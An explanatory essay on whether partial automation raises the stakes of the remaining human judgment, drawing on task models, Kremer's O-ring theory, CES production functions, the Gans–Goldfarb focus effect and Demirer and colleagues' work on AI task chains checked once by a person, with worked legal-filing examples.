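# Does Partial Automation Raise the Stakes of the Remaining Human Judgment?

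## What "stakes" means, and how economists model work made of many tasks

Partial automation means that machines do some of the tasks in a job and a person does the rest. Artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading it through office and professional work, where people often still decide, check or approve. When a machine does most of the work and a person does the last part, a mistake in that part may matter more than it used to, less, or about the same. Researchers disagree, partly because they interpret the question differently.

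Before automation, for example, a litigation lawyer and a few juniors read thousands of documents, pulled out the relevant ones, wrote up the facts, chose an argument and filed it with the court. Now software reads the documents and drafts the facts. The lawyer still chooses the argument, reviews the draft and signs the filing. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans also uses the example of a lawyer freed from document review, and asks whether the remaining work becomes a better job or just a smaller one. A separate question is whether the signature now carries higher stakes.

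"Stakes" can mean the *value of care*, which is how much expected output changes when the lawyer does the remaining step slightly better or worse. The value of care is high if an extra hour spent on the draft noticeably improves the client's chances. The word can also mean the *loss per mistake*, the damage done when one human judgment is wrong. A lawyer who signs a brief citing a case that does not exist may lose the motion and the client, so the loss per mistake can be large even if such mistakes are rare. Some people instead mean *escaped errors*, the share of accepted output that is faulty because the human check missed the fault.

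An invented example shows how these meanings differ. An office sends out 1,000 filings a year. The software puts a serious fault into 100 of the drafts, and the lawyer catches and repairs 80 of them, so 20 bad filings go out and the rate of escaped errors is 2 percent. If the office moves to clients with ten times as much money in dispute, the loss per mistake rises roughly tenfold, but the rate of escaped errors stays at 2 percent. If instead the lawyer gets careless and catches only 60 faults, the rate doubles to 4 percent, but the loss per mistake doesn't change. The value of care depends on both how often the drafts contain serious faults and how much a bad filing costs. In this office, catching one more of every hundred faults prevents one bad filing a year and saves what that filing would have cost.

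Most of the economic theory is about the value of care, although economists seldom use that phrase and built the theory to explain wages and employment.

### The standard task model

In what economists call the task model, a firm makes something by completing a set of tasks and gives each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, use a smartphone as their example: somebody or something has to design it, make the chip and the camera, assemble the parts, control quality, run the back office and sell the phone. With only one kind of worker, and leaving out some general productivity terms, the amount of task x that gets done is

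y(x) = ψₖ(x) · k(x) + ψₗ(x) · l(x)

Here k(x) is the machinery used in the task, l(x) is the labor, and the two ψ terms are how productive each is at that task. The plus sign means that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this as a fair description of narrow tasks, since a welding robot can for practical purposes replace a person at welding car parts. Automation happens when ψₖ(x) rises from zero, or a very low value, to a level at which the machine is cheaper than labor, and the firm gives the task to the machine. Workers lose that task (the displacement effect) and the product gets cheaper to make (the productivity effect).

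This process does not change ψₗ for the other tasks. A lawyer who used to do ten tasks and now does nine is as good at the nine as before. Demand for the nine and their price can change, because all the tasks go into one product. But how well a person does one task does not depend on who did the task next to it, or how well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, therefore describe the tasks in this literature as "technologically independent".

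Popular measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI use a cruder version of the same idea. They score each task by whether AI could do it or speed it up, then add up the scores. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026), by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author, points out that this treats tasks as separable, meaning that automating task A doesn't affect the productivity of task B, and the effect on the job is the sum of the effects on its tasks. Imas and the co-author think this assumption is almost certainly wrong for most jobs. A cook who skips a few steps in a recipe can ruin the whole dinner. The lawyer's exposure score would reflect that document review takes up a large share of the work and that software can do it, but it would contain no information about the signature.

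### Kremer's O-ring model

The main alternative comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), in which Michael Kremer tried to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, but it exploded in 1986 because it took off at a temperature that made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer took the name from that accident and argued that a lot of ordinary production works in a similar way. For example, garments with slight imperfections sell at half price, and a company with a good product and sound accounts can fail because of its marketing.

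Kremer gives each worker a quality, q, between 0 and 1, and defines it as the expected share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruins the product the other 5 percent. It can equally describe someone who always takes 5 percent off the value. Expected output is then

E(y) = kᵅ · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B

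where n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α measures how much capital contributes, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone does everything perfectly. The part that matters here is the bracket, in which the qualities multiply. Kremer also assumes that mistakes by different workers are independent of one another.

When the qualities of tasks are multiplied together, small flaws compound quickly. Ten tasks at a quality of 0.99 leave 0.904 of the product's full value, and ten at 0.95 leave only 0.599. Nine tasks at 0.99 and one at 0.5 have a high average quality, 0.941, but leave only 0.457, which is less than ten tasks at 0.95.

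The number of tasks in a job depends partly on how the work is divided. In Kremer's example, waiting on a table can count as one task done at a quality of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving and collecting payment) each done at about 0.99. The overall quality is the same either way. Similarly, splitting a lawyer's job description into more lines does not make the job more likely to go wrong, so "ten tasks" should be read as ten separate places where something can go wrong.

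In Kremer's model, a firm cannot replace one excellent worker with two mediocre ones within a single production chain, whereas the older way of treating skill allowed this. He gives the examples of advertising copywriters, chefs and quarterbacks. In the formula, extra workers of low quality can run a second production line, but they cannot raise any q on the first.

In this formula, the marginal gain from raising one worker's quality equals everyone else's qualities multiplied together, times n, B and the capital term. A worker's care is therefore worth more when their colleagues are better. Suppose the tenth worker improves from 0.90 to 0.95. If the other nine are at 0.99, output rises by 0.046 of full value. If they are at 0.80, it rises by only 0.007, because the product was probably spoiled anyway. Economists call tasks with this property quality complements. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans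 and Goldfarb, 2026) starts from this property and lets a machine take over some of the tasks.

Poor work on some tasks also reduces the value of doing the others well. Kremer considers an economy in which the quality of two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, falls by half. Output drops by 75 percent, and so does the benefit of higher quality in every other task, which gives workers there much less reason to improve their skills.

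A second version of Kremer's model, in which tasks are done in sequence, bears on the loss per mistake. Each stage adds to the output of the stage before, and a mistake destroys the item. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands if the rest was acceptable. A late mistake wastes everything that went in earlier, so firms put their most reliable people at the late stages. A signature on a court filing is also a last stage. However, the loss in Kremer's sequence is only the cost of the wasted inputs, while a client who loses a case usually loses much more than the lawyer's fee.

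### From perfect substitutes to the weakest input

How much a weak task hurts depends on how far strong ones can make up for it. Economists usually express this with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For n tasks of equal weight it is

Y = [ (1/n) · (x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + xₙ^((σ−1)/σ)) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where each x is the amount of one task, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task replaces less of another. When σ is infinite the tasks are perfect substitutes and Y is their plain average. As σ approaches one, Y becomes the geometric mean, known as the Cobb-Douglas form. When σ is zero, Y equals the smallest x and nothing else counts. That last case is the Leontief form. Demirer and colleagues use it for a sequence of work steps that must all be completed, some of them in runs of AI steps where a person checks only the final output.

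Macroeconomists put quantities into this function, but qualities work just as well for illustration. Here are nine tasks at 0.99 and one at 0.5 again, under different assumptions:

| How the tasks combine | Output | Gain if the weak task rises from 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) | 0.941 | 0.010 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 0.925 | 0.017 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.902 | 0.028 |
| Leontief (σ = 0) | 0.500 | 0.100 |
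| Kremer's product | 0.457 | 0.091 |

The right-hand column shows the value of care at the weak task, which is ten times as large in the Leontief case as under perfect substitutes. In the Leontief case, care at each of the nine good tasks has zero value, because improving them changes nothing until somebody fixes the tenth.

Kremer's product has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, the same as Cobb-Douglas, yet it gives the lowest output in the table for two reasons. First, quality cannot exceed 1, so if nine tasks are perfect and the tenth is at 0.5, output is still halved, whereas an ordinary Cobb-Douglas producer could compensate by using more of the other inputs. Second, each flaw in Kremer's formula reduces total output in full proportion, while CES averages the flaws. Kremer treats the strength of this compounding as an empirical question. Many of his results about who works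 with whom hold in milder versions of the formula, and he expects the right version to differ between industries.

In this literature, "complements" usually means that the elasticity is below one, and "strong complementarity" means that it is well below one, toward the Leontief end. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still give only a limited total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and credit the idea partly to Kremer.

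In their slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would grow if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed. Output would grow by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). For a third of all costs, their rough figure for cognitive work, the factor is 1.14 at an elasticity σ of 0.25, 1.5 at their baseline of 0.5, and 3.38 at 0.75. The result is therefore very sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely. Their baseline is also for whole sectors of the economy, and there is no particular reason to think the tasks inside a law office combine in the same way.

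At the other end of the scale, human work becomes optional. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether anyone would miss the workers if they stayed home. As long as some tasks need people, the value of an extra worker grows in step with total output. But if machines can do every task, labor simply adds to what machines produce, and an extra worker is worth only the computing they save, however large the economy gets.

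### A needed step and a backstop

All of these formulas assume that every unit of output requires the human task and that the task adds something each time. Some human work is like that. If nobody chooses an argument, there is no filing, and a badly chosen argument spoils the filing even when the software has summarized every document correctly. If the machine gets its part right with probability m and the person gets theirs right with probability h, the filing is good with probability m · h, which is 0.81 when both are 0.9.

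Reading the software's draft for invented citations is a different kind of work. It changes the filing only when the software has made a mistake. A check of this kind is a *backstop*. Suppose the lawyer catches a share d of the machine's faults (the detection rate), repairs the ones caught and never spoils a good draft. The filing is then good with probability

1 − (1 − m) · (1 − d)

because it goes out bad only if the machine errs and the lawyer misses it. With m and d both at 0.9 that is 0.99. The same two reliabilities gave 0.81 when the human step was a needed one.

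At the end of his paper, Kremer mentions a similar case, a backup pilot who sits in the cockpit in case the first pilot fails. He points out that skill interacts in the opposite direction there, so firms would do best to pair their most skilled workers with their least skilled. In the basic O-ring model, they pair workers of similar skill. The comparison with a lawyer is imperfect because a failing pilot is often easy to notice, while a fault in a fluent draft has to be found before anyone can repair it.

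A lawyer's signature can cover both kinds of work, and the mix depends on how the office divides the drafting. If the lawyer settles the argument first and uses the software's summary as raw material, she is mostly performing a needed step. She is mostly a backstop if she receives a finished brief, argument included, and reads it over before signing, even if the court requires her signature on every filing.

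## The case that automation makes the remaining human work more valuable

Economists who expect automation to raise the value of the remaining human work usually have in mind a necessary step, such as choosing the argument for a legal filing. They argue that taking care over this step matters more when machines do the other tasks well, because the quality of the human decision then has a larger effect on the value of the finished product.

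Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, extends Kremer's point about good colleagues to machines. When machines make the other steps in production more reliable, improving the human step becomes more valuable. Autor concludes that automation generally complements the tasks it cannot take over, and he applies this to machines that make a step cheaper or faster as well as to those that make it more reliable. The claim about cheaper or faster steps needs a separate argument, because only quality multiplies in Kremer's formula. A cheaper step raises the value of the others by making it worthwhile to produce more, so the effect depends on people wanting to buy more.

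Another version of the argument divides a single decision into prediction and judgment. In the medical example in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), diagnosing a patient is prediction, and discussing how the patient feels about a treatment's risks and side effects is judgment. Machines lower the cost of prediction, so doctors diagnose more often, and somebody has to decide what to do about each diagnosis. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) make the same point in *Prediction Machines* with the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of rain is not much use to people who don't know how much they mind getting wet or carrying the umbrella.

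*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models this argument, using "judgment" to mean working out how good or bad each possible result would be. A bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent needs to know, besides the predicted chance of fraud, how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer or by letting a thief through. In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. They don't know which of two situations they are in, and they need time to work out whether the risky action would be better in each. A prediction lets them think only about the situation they are in, when they might otherwise have spent the time on one that never arises, so an hour of thought is more likely to improve the decision.

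This makes prediction and judgment complements, but Agrawal and colleagues also prove that better prediction lowers the value of further improving judgment when judgment is already so quick that the person would have been willing to think through both situations anyway. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) find that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers the return to others. Gans explains in slides published by the Technology Policy Institute (2017) that good prediction makes people readier to take risky actions, so noticing a hidden drawback becomes more useful and noticing a hidden opportunity becomes less useful. For example, if software forecasts trials well enough that a law office now sues where it used to settle, a lawyer adds more by seeing that the suit would ruin the client's relationship with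 a supplier, and less by spotting good cases that everyone else would have settled.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a popular version of the argument at a press briefing in May 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Amodei credited it to Imas and to Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and people become about ten times as productive. The tenfold figure fits Amdahl's law, which Amodei also mentioned. This rule from computer science holds that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If nine-tenths of the work on a filing took no time, a lawyer could finish ten filings in the time one used to take. If AI did that part ten times faster instead, the lawyer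 could finish about five. The argument is only about speed, so it doesn't settle whether the lawyer's own part has to be any better than before.

### Gans and Goldfarb's model

Gans and Goldfarb combine Kremer's multiplication with a limit on the worker's time. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the steps in a simple version. A job has n tasks, and output is the product of their qualities:

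Y = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

The worker has h hours. Spending hₛ hours on task s gives it a quality of a · hₛ, where a is the worker's productivity and is the same for every task. Since the tasks are alike and their qualities multiply, the worker does best to split the time evenly. Each task gets h/n hours, and output is

Y₀ = (a · h/n)ⁿ

The firm can rent a machine for any task. The machine costs r, does the task at a fixed quality θ, and needs none of the worker's time. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the other n − k, and output becomes

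Y₁ = θᵏ · (a · h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Call the worker's old quality q₀, which equals a · h/n. Comparing the two expressions shows that output rises if

θ > q₀ · ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The term that multiplies q₀ is always less than one, so output can rise even when the machine does its tasks worse than the person did. The machine only has to be half as good as the person if the firm automates five tasks out of ten, and 77 percent as good if it automates nine.

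Automation can make the remaining human work more valuable because workers can spend the freed time doing their other tasks better, which is called the focus effect. When machines take five of ten tasks, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other five and double its quality. Because the task qualities multiply together, these five doublings multiply output by 32, which can make up for a lot of mediocre machine work. Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and prepares better for a difficult negotiation.

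Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the next. Suppose the machines are exactly as good as the worker was at each of ten tasks. Automating one task multiplies output by 2.6, two by 6, three by 12, four by 21, five by 32 and six by 39. Up to the fifth task, each machine adds more output than the one before. If each machine rents for 6.5 times the original output, no number of machines is profitable. At 6 times, one machine alone would lose money but six together would be profitable, so a small fall in rent takes the firm from automating nothing to automating six tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption, and small improvements in machine quality can also trigger it.

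*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper on the economics of AI, describes a different mechanism that produces the same pattern. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so people keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise labor income, because it increases the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. In the simple version above, automation has two opposing effects on the value of an extra hour of work. Output is larger, so a given percentage improvement is worth more. But before automation, an extra 1 percent of working time improved all ten tasks and raised output by about 10 percent. With nine tasks automated, it improves only one task and raises output by 1 percent.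 When the machines match the worker's old quality, the two effects cancel and an extra hour is worth what it was before. If the worker's old quality was 0.9 and the machines manage 0.99, an extra hour is worth 2.4 times as much. If they manage only 0.8, it is worth about a third as much, even though total output more than triples. A firm could therefore benefit greatly from automation while having less reason to pay for another hour of human work.

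### How much a point of human quality is worth

The effect on the value of care is easiest to see without the time budget. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Gans and Goldfarb. A filing again takes ten tasks, and quality is the probability that a task is done correctly. The lawyer keeps the tenth task, choosing the argument, and machines may take over the other nine.

Before automation, people do each of those nine tasks at a quality of 0.9, so all nine come out right with probability 0.9⁹, or 0.387. In about 39 filings out of 100, the choice of argument determines whether the filing is good. The other 61 are bad whichever argument the lawyer chooses, because at least one of the nine tasks went wrong. If the lawyer gets one percentage point better at choosing arguments, the share of good filings rises by 0.387 percentage points.

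If machines do the nine tasks at 0.99, the same improvement raises the share by 0.914 points, because the rest of the filing is now sound 91% of the time. That makes the lawyer's care 2.4 times as valuable as before. If they do the tasks at 0.8, the improvement raises the share by only 0.134 points, which cuts the value of that care by about two-thirds. The effect depends on how the machines compare with whoever did the work before. An office that replaces very careful juniors with good but less reliable software lowers the value of the senior lawyer's care, even if it saves a lot of money.

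In this example, a lawyer who spoils a sound filing with a bad argument causes the client the same loss as before. The only change is that more filings are sound enough to spoil. The result also applies only when the lawyer's step is necessary. If the lawyer is there just to catch the machine's faults, better machines leave fewer to catch, so the lawyer's checking is worth less.

Benzell and Myers reach a similar result in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), using a CES function of two tasks. Each worker uses a machine for the first task if the machine is better at it. Once the machine is better than every worker at that task, workers differ only in how well they do the second. If the tasks are complements, the gap in output between workers then widens as the machine improves. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output is the square root of the product of the machine's capability and the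 worker's skill at the second task. Two workers with skills of 4 and 1 produce 4 and 2 units with a machine of capability 4, and 8 and 4 units with a machine of capability 16, so the gap grows from 2 units to 4.

Experiments have not yet tested this properly. Benzell and Myers list ten studies of generative AI at work. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven of them, including studies of legal work, coding and customer support, and widened it in the other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. Both results are consistent with the theory. If the same people are good at both tasks, an early machine mostly helps those who were bad at the task it does, and skill at the other task becomes decisive only when the machine improves. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to measure each worker's skill at each task and compare it with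 the machine's, as Benzell and Myers recommend.

### If quality has a ceiling

The formula for human quality, a · hₛ, has no upper limit. It implies that a lawyer who used to do ten tasks at a quality of 0.9, and now has all day for one of them, does it at a quality of 9. But quality can't exceed 1 if it is a probability, or a share of the product's maximum value as in Kremer's model. The lawyer can then improve from 0.9 to at most 1, a gain of 11 percent rather than a tenfold one.

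Suppose that a task fails 10 percent of the time with the original hours, 1 percent with twice the hours, 0.1 percent with three times the hours, and so on. This probably overstates how much extra time helps in most office work. Suppose also that the machines do their tasks at 0.9, as well as the lawyer did, so that any gain in output comes from the focus effect alone.

| Tasks automated, out of ten | Hours on each remaining task | Output with no ceiling | Output with a ceiling of 1 |
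|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as before | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.1 times | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2 times | 11.2 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 10 times | 3.5 | 0.39 |

With five tasks automated, the focus effect multiplies output by 32 without a ceiling and by 1.6 with one. With nine automated, the figures are 10 and 1.11. The ceiling also means machines have to be better before they are worth using. Automating nine tasks raises output if the machines reach a quality of 0.70 without a ceiling, but with one they need 0.89, which is practically as good as the lawyer.

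In both columns, output is lower with nine tasks automated than with five, because most of the tasks are then done at the machine's 0.9 and only one benefits from the extra time. Judged on quality alone, then, Amodei's 90 percent is a poor example of the focus effect. The case for automating that much depends on the machines being better than people or on the time they save. With machines at 0.99, output rises to 0.91 even with the ceiling, and it would still be 0.82 if the lawyer gave the tenth task no extra time.

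The focus effect is larger for people who were badly rushed. Someone who did every task at a quality of 0.5 for lack of time can still double the quality of the last remaining task. The effect is also larger where quality has no obvious limit, as perhaps in designing a product or planning a campaign, although even there the tenth hour is unlikely to add as much as the first.

Because quality has a ceiling, a lawyer who already has all day for one decision would gain almost nothing from more time, but doing it worse would still do as much harm as ever. With the other nine tasks at 0.99, each point of quality the lawyer loses through haste or inattention lowers the share of good filings by 0.914 points.

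### Demand for the product

If automation saves nine-tenths of a lawyer's time, the office would probably give the lawyer more filings or employ fewer lawyers, depending on demand, rather than have the lawyer spend ten times as long on each argument.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* uses the example of a firm in which ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and customers still want only ten in total, the firm fires nine people. If customers buy many more at the lower price, it hires. The dividing line is an elasticity of demand of one, where a given percentage fall in price produces an equal percentage rise in sales. If the price falls to a tenth and the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise to about 32 calculators a day and the firm needs about three workers. If the elasticity is 1.5, sales rise to about 316 and it needs about 32 workers.

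Historical cases are mixed. Autor points out that as farming became much more productive, households spent a shrinking share of their income on food, whereas health care's share of spending has grown as its technology has improved. His best-known example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Between 1988 and 2004, the average branch lost over a third of its tellers, but branches had become cheaper to run, and with some help from deregulation, banks increased their number of urban branches by over 40 percent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling services such as credit cards.

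The teller example supports the demand argument better than the O-ring argument, because the figures count jobs and don't measure whether a bank gained more than before from having a good teller. Lichtenberg cites the cash machine as a cautionary case because teller employment eventually fell sharply as activity moved away from branches. Amodei raised a related worry at the same briefing, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". Firms can cut staff much sooner than customers can find uses for cheaper services.

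Autor notes that even where demand grows, newcomers can compete away the gains in pay if many people can do the remaining tasks. When house prices rose, for example, so many people became real estate brokers that brokers' average earnings did not rise. Gans adds that the outcome depends on whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job, which Autor has studied with Neil Thompson.

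Falling prices also change the value of care, but differently for the firm and the client. Suppose the price of a good filing falls from $1,000 to $100, while machines raise the quality of each of the other nine tasks from 0.9 to 0.99. Raising the quality of the lawyer's argument by 0.01 used to earn the firm an extra $3.87 per filing and now earns it 91 cents, so the firm has less reason to let the lawyer spend extra time on any one filing. But if the lawyer now handles ten filings in the time one used to take, the same improvement across all ten is worth $9.14, so the firm has more reason to hire a good lawyer. The client, whose case is worth as much as before, gains 2.4 times as much as before from a 0.01 improvement in the argument.

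### The incentive to automate the last task

The multiplier that makes a careful lawyer more valuable also makes a better machine more valuable. With nine tasks at 0.99, an extra point of quality on the tenth adds 0.914 points to output, whether a person or a machine supplies it. The firm also gains more from automating the last task in a job than an earlier one. In an example from *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, automating one task costs $10 million. If the job contains 19 other tasks that machines can't do, the firm still has to employ someone, but if this is the last task, it saves the whole wage.

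Imas and a co-author conclude that jobs with few tasks are in the most danger. They worry more about long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, who also have to research, advise, coordinate and look after clients. An AI system may do the first pass of the analysis and the slides, but the firm still needs the consultant for the rest. The consultant is safer only while several tasks remain. Once machines do nine of the consultant's ten tasks, the job has as few tasks left as the truck driver's. A commenter on the essay inferred that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable until the firm automates the last task, and then lose their jobs almost overnight.

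Gans accepts that better automation can keep raising the value of a person's work as long as the bottleneck needs a person. Once full automation is a credible option, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker may contribute more than ever while the firm has a better alternative to employing them. That alternative can matter before anyone uses it. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models a developer that demonstrates a machine in public before licensing it. The demonstration makes the human work less meaningful and so less valuable, which helps the developer sell the machine.

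Firms can also redraw jobs instead of abolishing them, which may benefit different people from those who lose tasks. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that this can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert job that included the automated task. In a law office, the partner who decides the strategy might gain while the juniors who reviewed documents are no longer needed. Care at the remaining step would become more valuable, as the O-ring argument predicts, but most of the people who used to work on the filing would not benefit.

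How long a person keeps the last task depends partly on whether anyone can write down how to do it. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will take the common situations, in which people already know the best action and can turn it into a rule. Machines may also take the situations that nobody can predict well, since a person would fall back on a default action that a machine could follow. People would keep the cases in between, which are too rare for a rule but predictable enough to be worth thinking about. Better prediction adds to these cases, but each human decision gives the firm a chance to study it and program it. The amount of work left for human judgment therefore depends on whether better prediction adds cases faster than firms program them.

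## The case that errors collect where a person checks

A lawyer who reads a finished brief before signing it has fewer errors to catch when the software improves, but only if each check covers the same amount of work. An office with better software may instead give it more of the steps and check less often, until one reading at the end has to catch the errors from all of them. More errors can then get through even as the software improves.

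### Why firms remove the checks in between

Demirer and colleagues explain why a firm that wants to save its workers' time would do this. They describe production as a fixed sequence of steps, which other economists call tasks. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person checks the result, and automated if AI does it and nobody checks. Automated steps occur only inside an AI chain, where each step's output goes straight into the next and a person checks the final output. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question and has AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report. The data scientist then reads the report, without checking the data or the analysis separately, and presents the findings.

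Suppose it takes a worker time t to prompt the AI and check one attempt at a step, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. After a failure the worker tries again, so the step needs 1/q attempts on average and takes t/q in expected time. In a chain, every step has to succeed in the same attempt:

expected time = t / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)

Here t is the time to prompt and check only the last step. A longer chain doesn't add checking time per attempt, but more of the attempts fail.

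Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, in arbitrary units of time:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If the firm decides about each step separately, a person does steps 1 and 2, AI does step 3, and the total is 35.4. If AI does all three in a chain, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 · 0.30 · 0.90, or 0.2565, so the worker needs 3.9 attempts on average. At 4 units each, the total is 15.6.

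The cheapest arrangement therefore gives AI a step that it gets wrong 70 percent of the time, even though a person could do that step in about half the time AI would need for it alone. This is mostly because of step 1, which AI does reliably but which takes as long to check as to do. The firm can skip that check by passing the result straight to another AI step, but not if a person takes over at step 2.

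Most of the saving comes from dropping the check after step 1. If a firm keeps a check after step 2, the total is only 16.7, so removing that check too saves about one more unit of time.

The result also depends on the assumption that checking the end of a chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. Demirer and colleagues note that adding a little checking time for each step in the chain would not change the pattern. Adding a lot would change it. A worker who rechecked all three steps on every attempt would take 32.5 units of time per attempt and about 127 in total, more than three times the total without a chain.

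Firms may also save on the checker's wages. In the long-run version of the model, firms redraw jobs and pay for the skills each job requires. The automated steps require no skill, and checking a chain requires only the skill to check its last step, so an office could employ someone who can judge whether a report reads well but has never run an analysis. The model assumes that checkers miss nothing, so this doesn't affect quality there, but in practice such a person might well fail to notice that the report rests on the wrong data.

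### Evidence that AI steps cluster

If firms do chain steps together, we would expect AI to do runs of neighboring steps rather than isolated ones. Suppose two steps each take 8 units of time by hand, or 6 units to prompt AI and check its work, and AI succeeds at each step 70% of the time. Done separately with AI, each step would take 8.6 units on average, including retries, so people do both by hand. If the steps are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, which takes 12.2 units on average instead of 16. If steps that AI does badly come between them, the firm doesn't use AI.

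Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in O*NET, a US government database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They identified the tasks people already use AI for from data that Anthropic had compiled from conversations with its chatbot Claude. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order workers do them, so they had a language model put them in order. They also used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had recorded in sequence. They gave each step the AI label of the most similar O*NET task.

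Demirer and colleagues found that runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes, both longer than in thousands of random rearrangements. When they compared similar occupations or similar kinds of work in O*NET, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task immediately before or after. Tasks two places away made no clear difference. Business processes used AI for fewer of their steps when the AI-suitable steps were scattered, but the estimate for occupations was too imprecise to tell whether the same was true there.

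Demirer and colleagues describe these as associations, not effects of chaining. Since the average run was 1.45 tasks long, more than half of the runs must have been a single task. The data also don't show whether anyone looked at the work between tasks, which matters more for escaped errors. A data scientist who read the AI's analysis carefully before asking for the report would produce the same run of AI tasks as one who never opened the analysis. The usage data come from a 2025 release, and Demirer and colleagues expect chains to get longer as AI improves.

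### If the checker misses some faults

A worker in this model keeps trying until the AI succeeds, which implies that the worker recognizes every failure. Bad output then wastes the worker's time but is never passed on. The following illustrative calculation, which does not come from Demirer and colleagues, drops that assumption.

Let d again be the detection rate, and suppose the checker never rejects a good output. With probability q an attempt is good and the checker accepts it. With probability (1 − q) · d it is faulty, the checker catches it and the AI tries again. With probability (1 − q) · (1 − d) it is faulty and the checker accepts it anyway. The faulty share of accepted output is therefore

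(1 − q) · (1 − d) / [q + (1 − q) · (1 − d)]

| Work given to AI before one check | Success rate per attempt | Faulty share at 70% detection | at 90% | at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.9 | 0.90 | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Three steps at 0.9 each | 0.729 | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| The three-step chain above | 0.2565 | 46.5% | 22.5% | 2.8% |

If the checker catches 90 percent of faults, the single step leaves about 11 faulty items in every 1,000 accepted, and the three-step chain leaves about 225. To get the chain down to 11, the checker would have to catch 99.6 percent of faults. Only evidence can show whether people catch close to 90 percent of a machine's errors. The calculation also assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which they may not be.

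Careful checking can also become far more valuable when a firm uses better machines for work that the machines often get wrong. If the detection rate rises from 90 to 91 percent, the faulty share falls by about 0.1 percentage points for the single step and by 1.8 points for the chain, roughly sixteen times as much.

However, a manager who measures only time would mistake careless checking for productivity. At 90 percent detection, the worker accepts an output after 3.0 attempts on average instead of 3.9, so the chain takes 12.1 units of time rather than 15.6. A checker who approved everything would finish in 4 units, but 74 percent of the output would be faulty.

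Most of the 22.5 percent comes from letting AI do step 2, not from the missing checks. If AI did all three steps and a person checked each one separately at 90 percent detection, about 20 percent of the output would still be faulty. When each of the three steps has a 0.9 chance of being done correctly, separate checks leave 3.3 percent faulty and a single check at the end leaves 3.6 percent. One check is nearly as good as three, provided that early faults are as easy to see at the end as when they occurred.

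A check at the end probably often misses errors that a check after each step would have caught. A lawyer can look up a case that the brief cites, but a relevant document that the software left out of its summary won't appear in the brief. If the final check catches only 70 percent of faults, where checks after each step would have caught 90 percent, the faulty share for the three equal steps is 10.0 percent instead of 3.3. The damage from removing intermediate checks therefore depends mainly on how well the final output reveals earlier mistakes.

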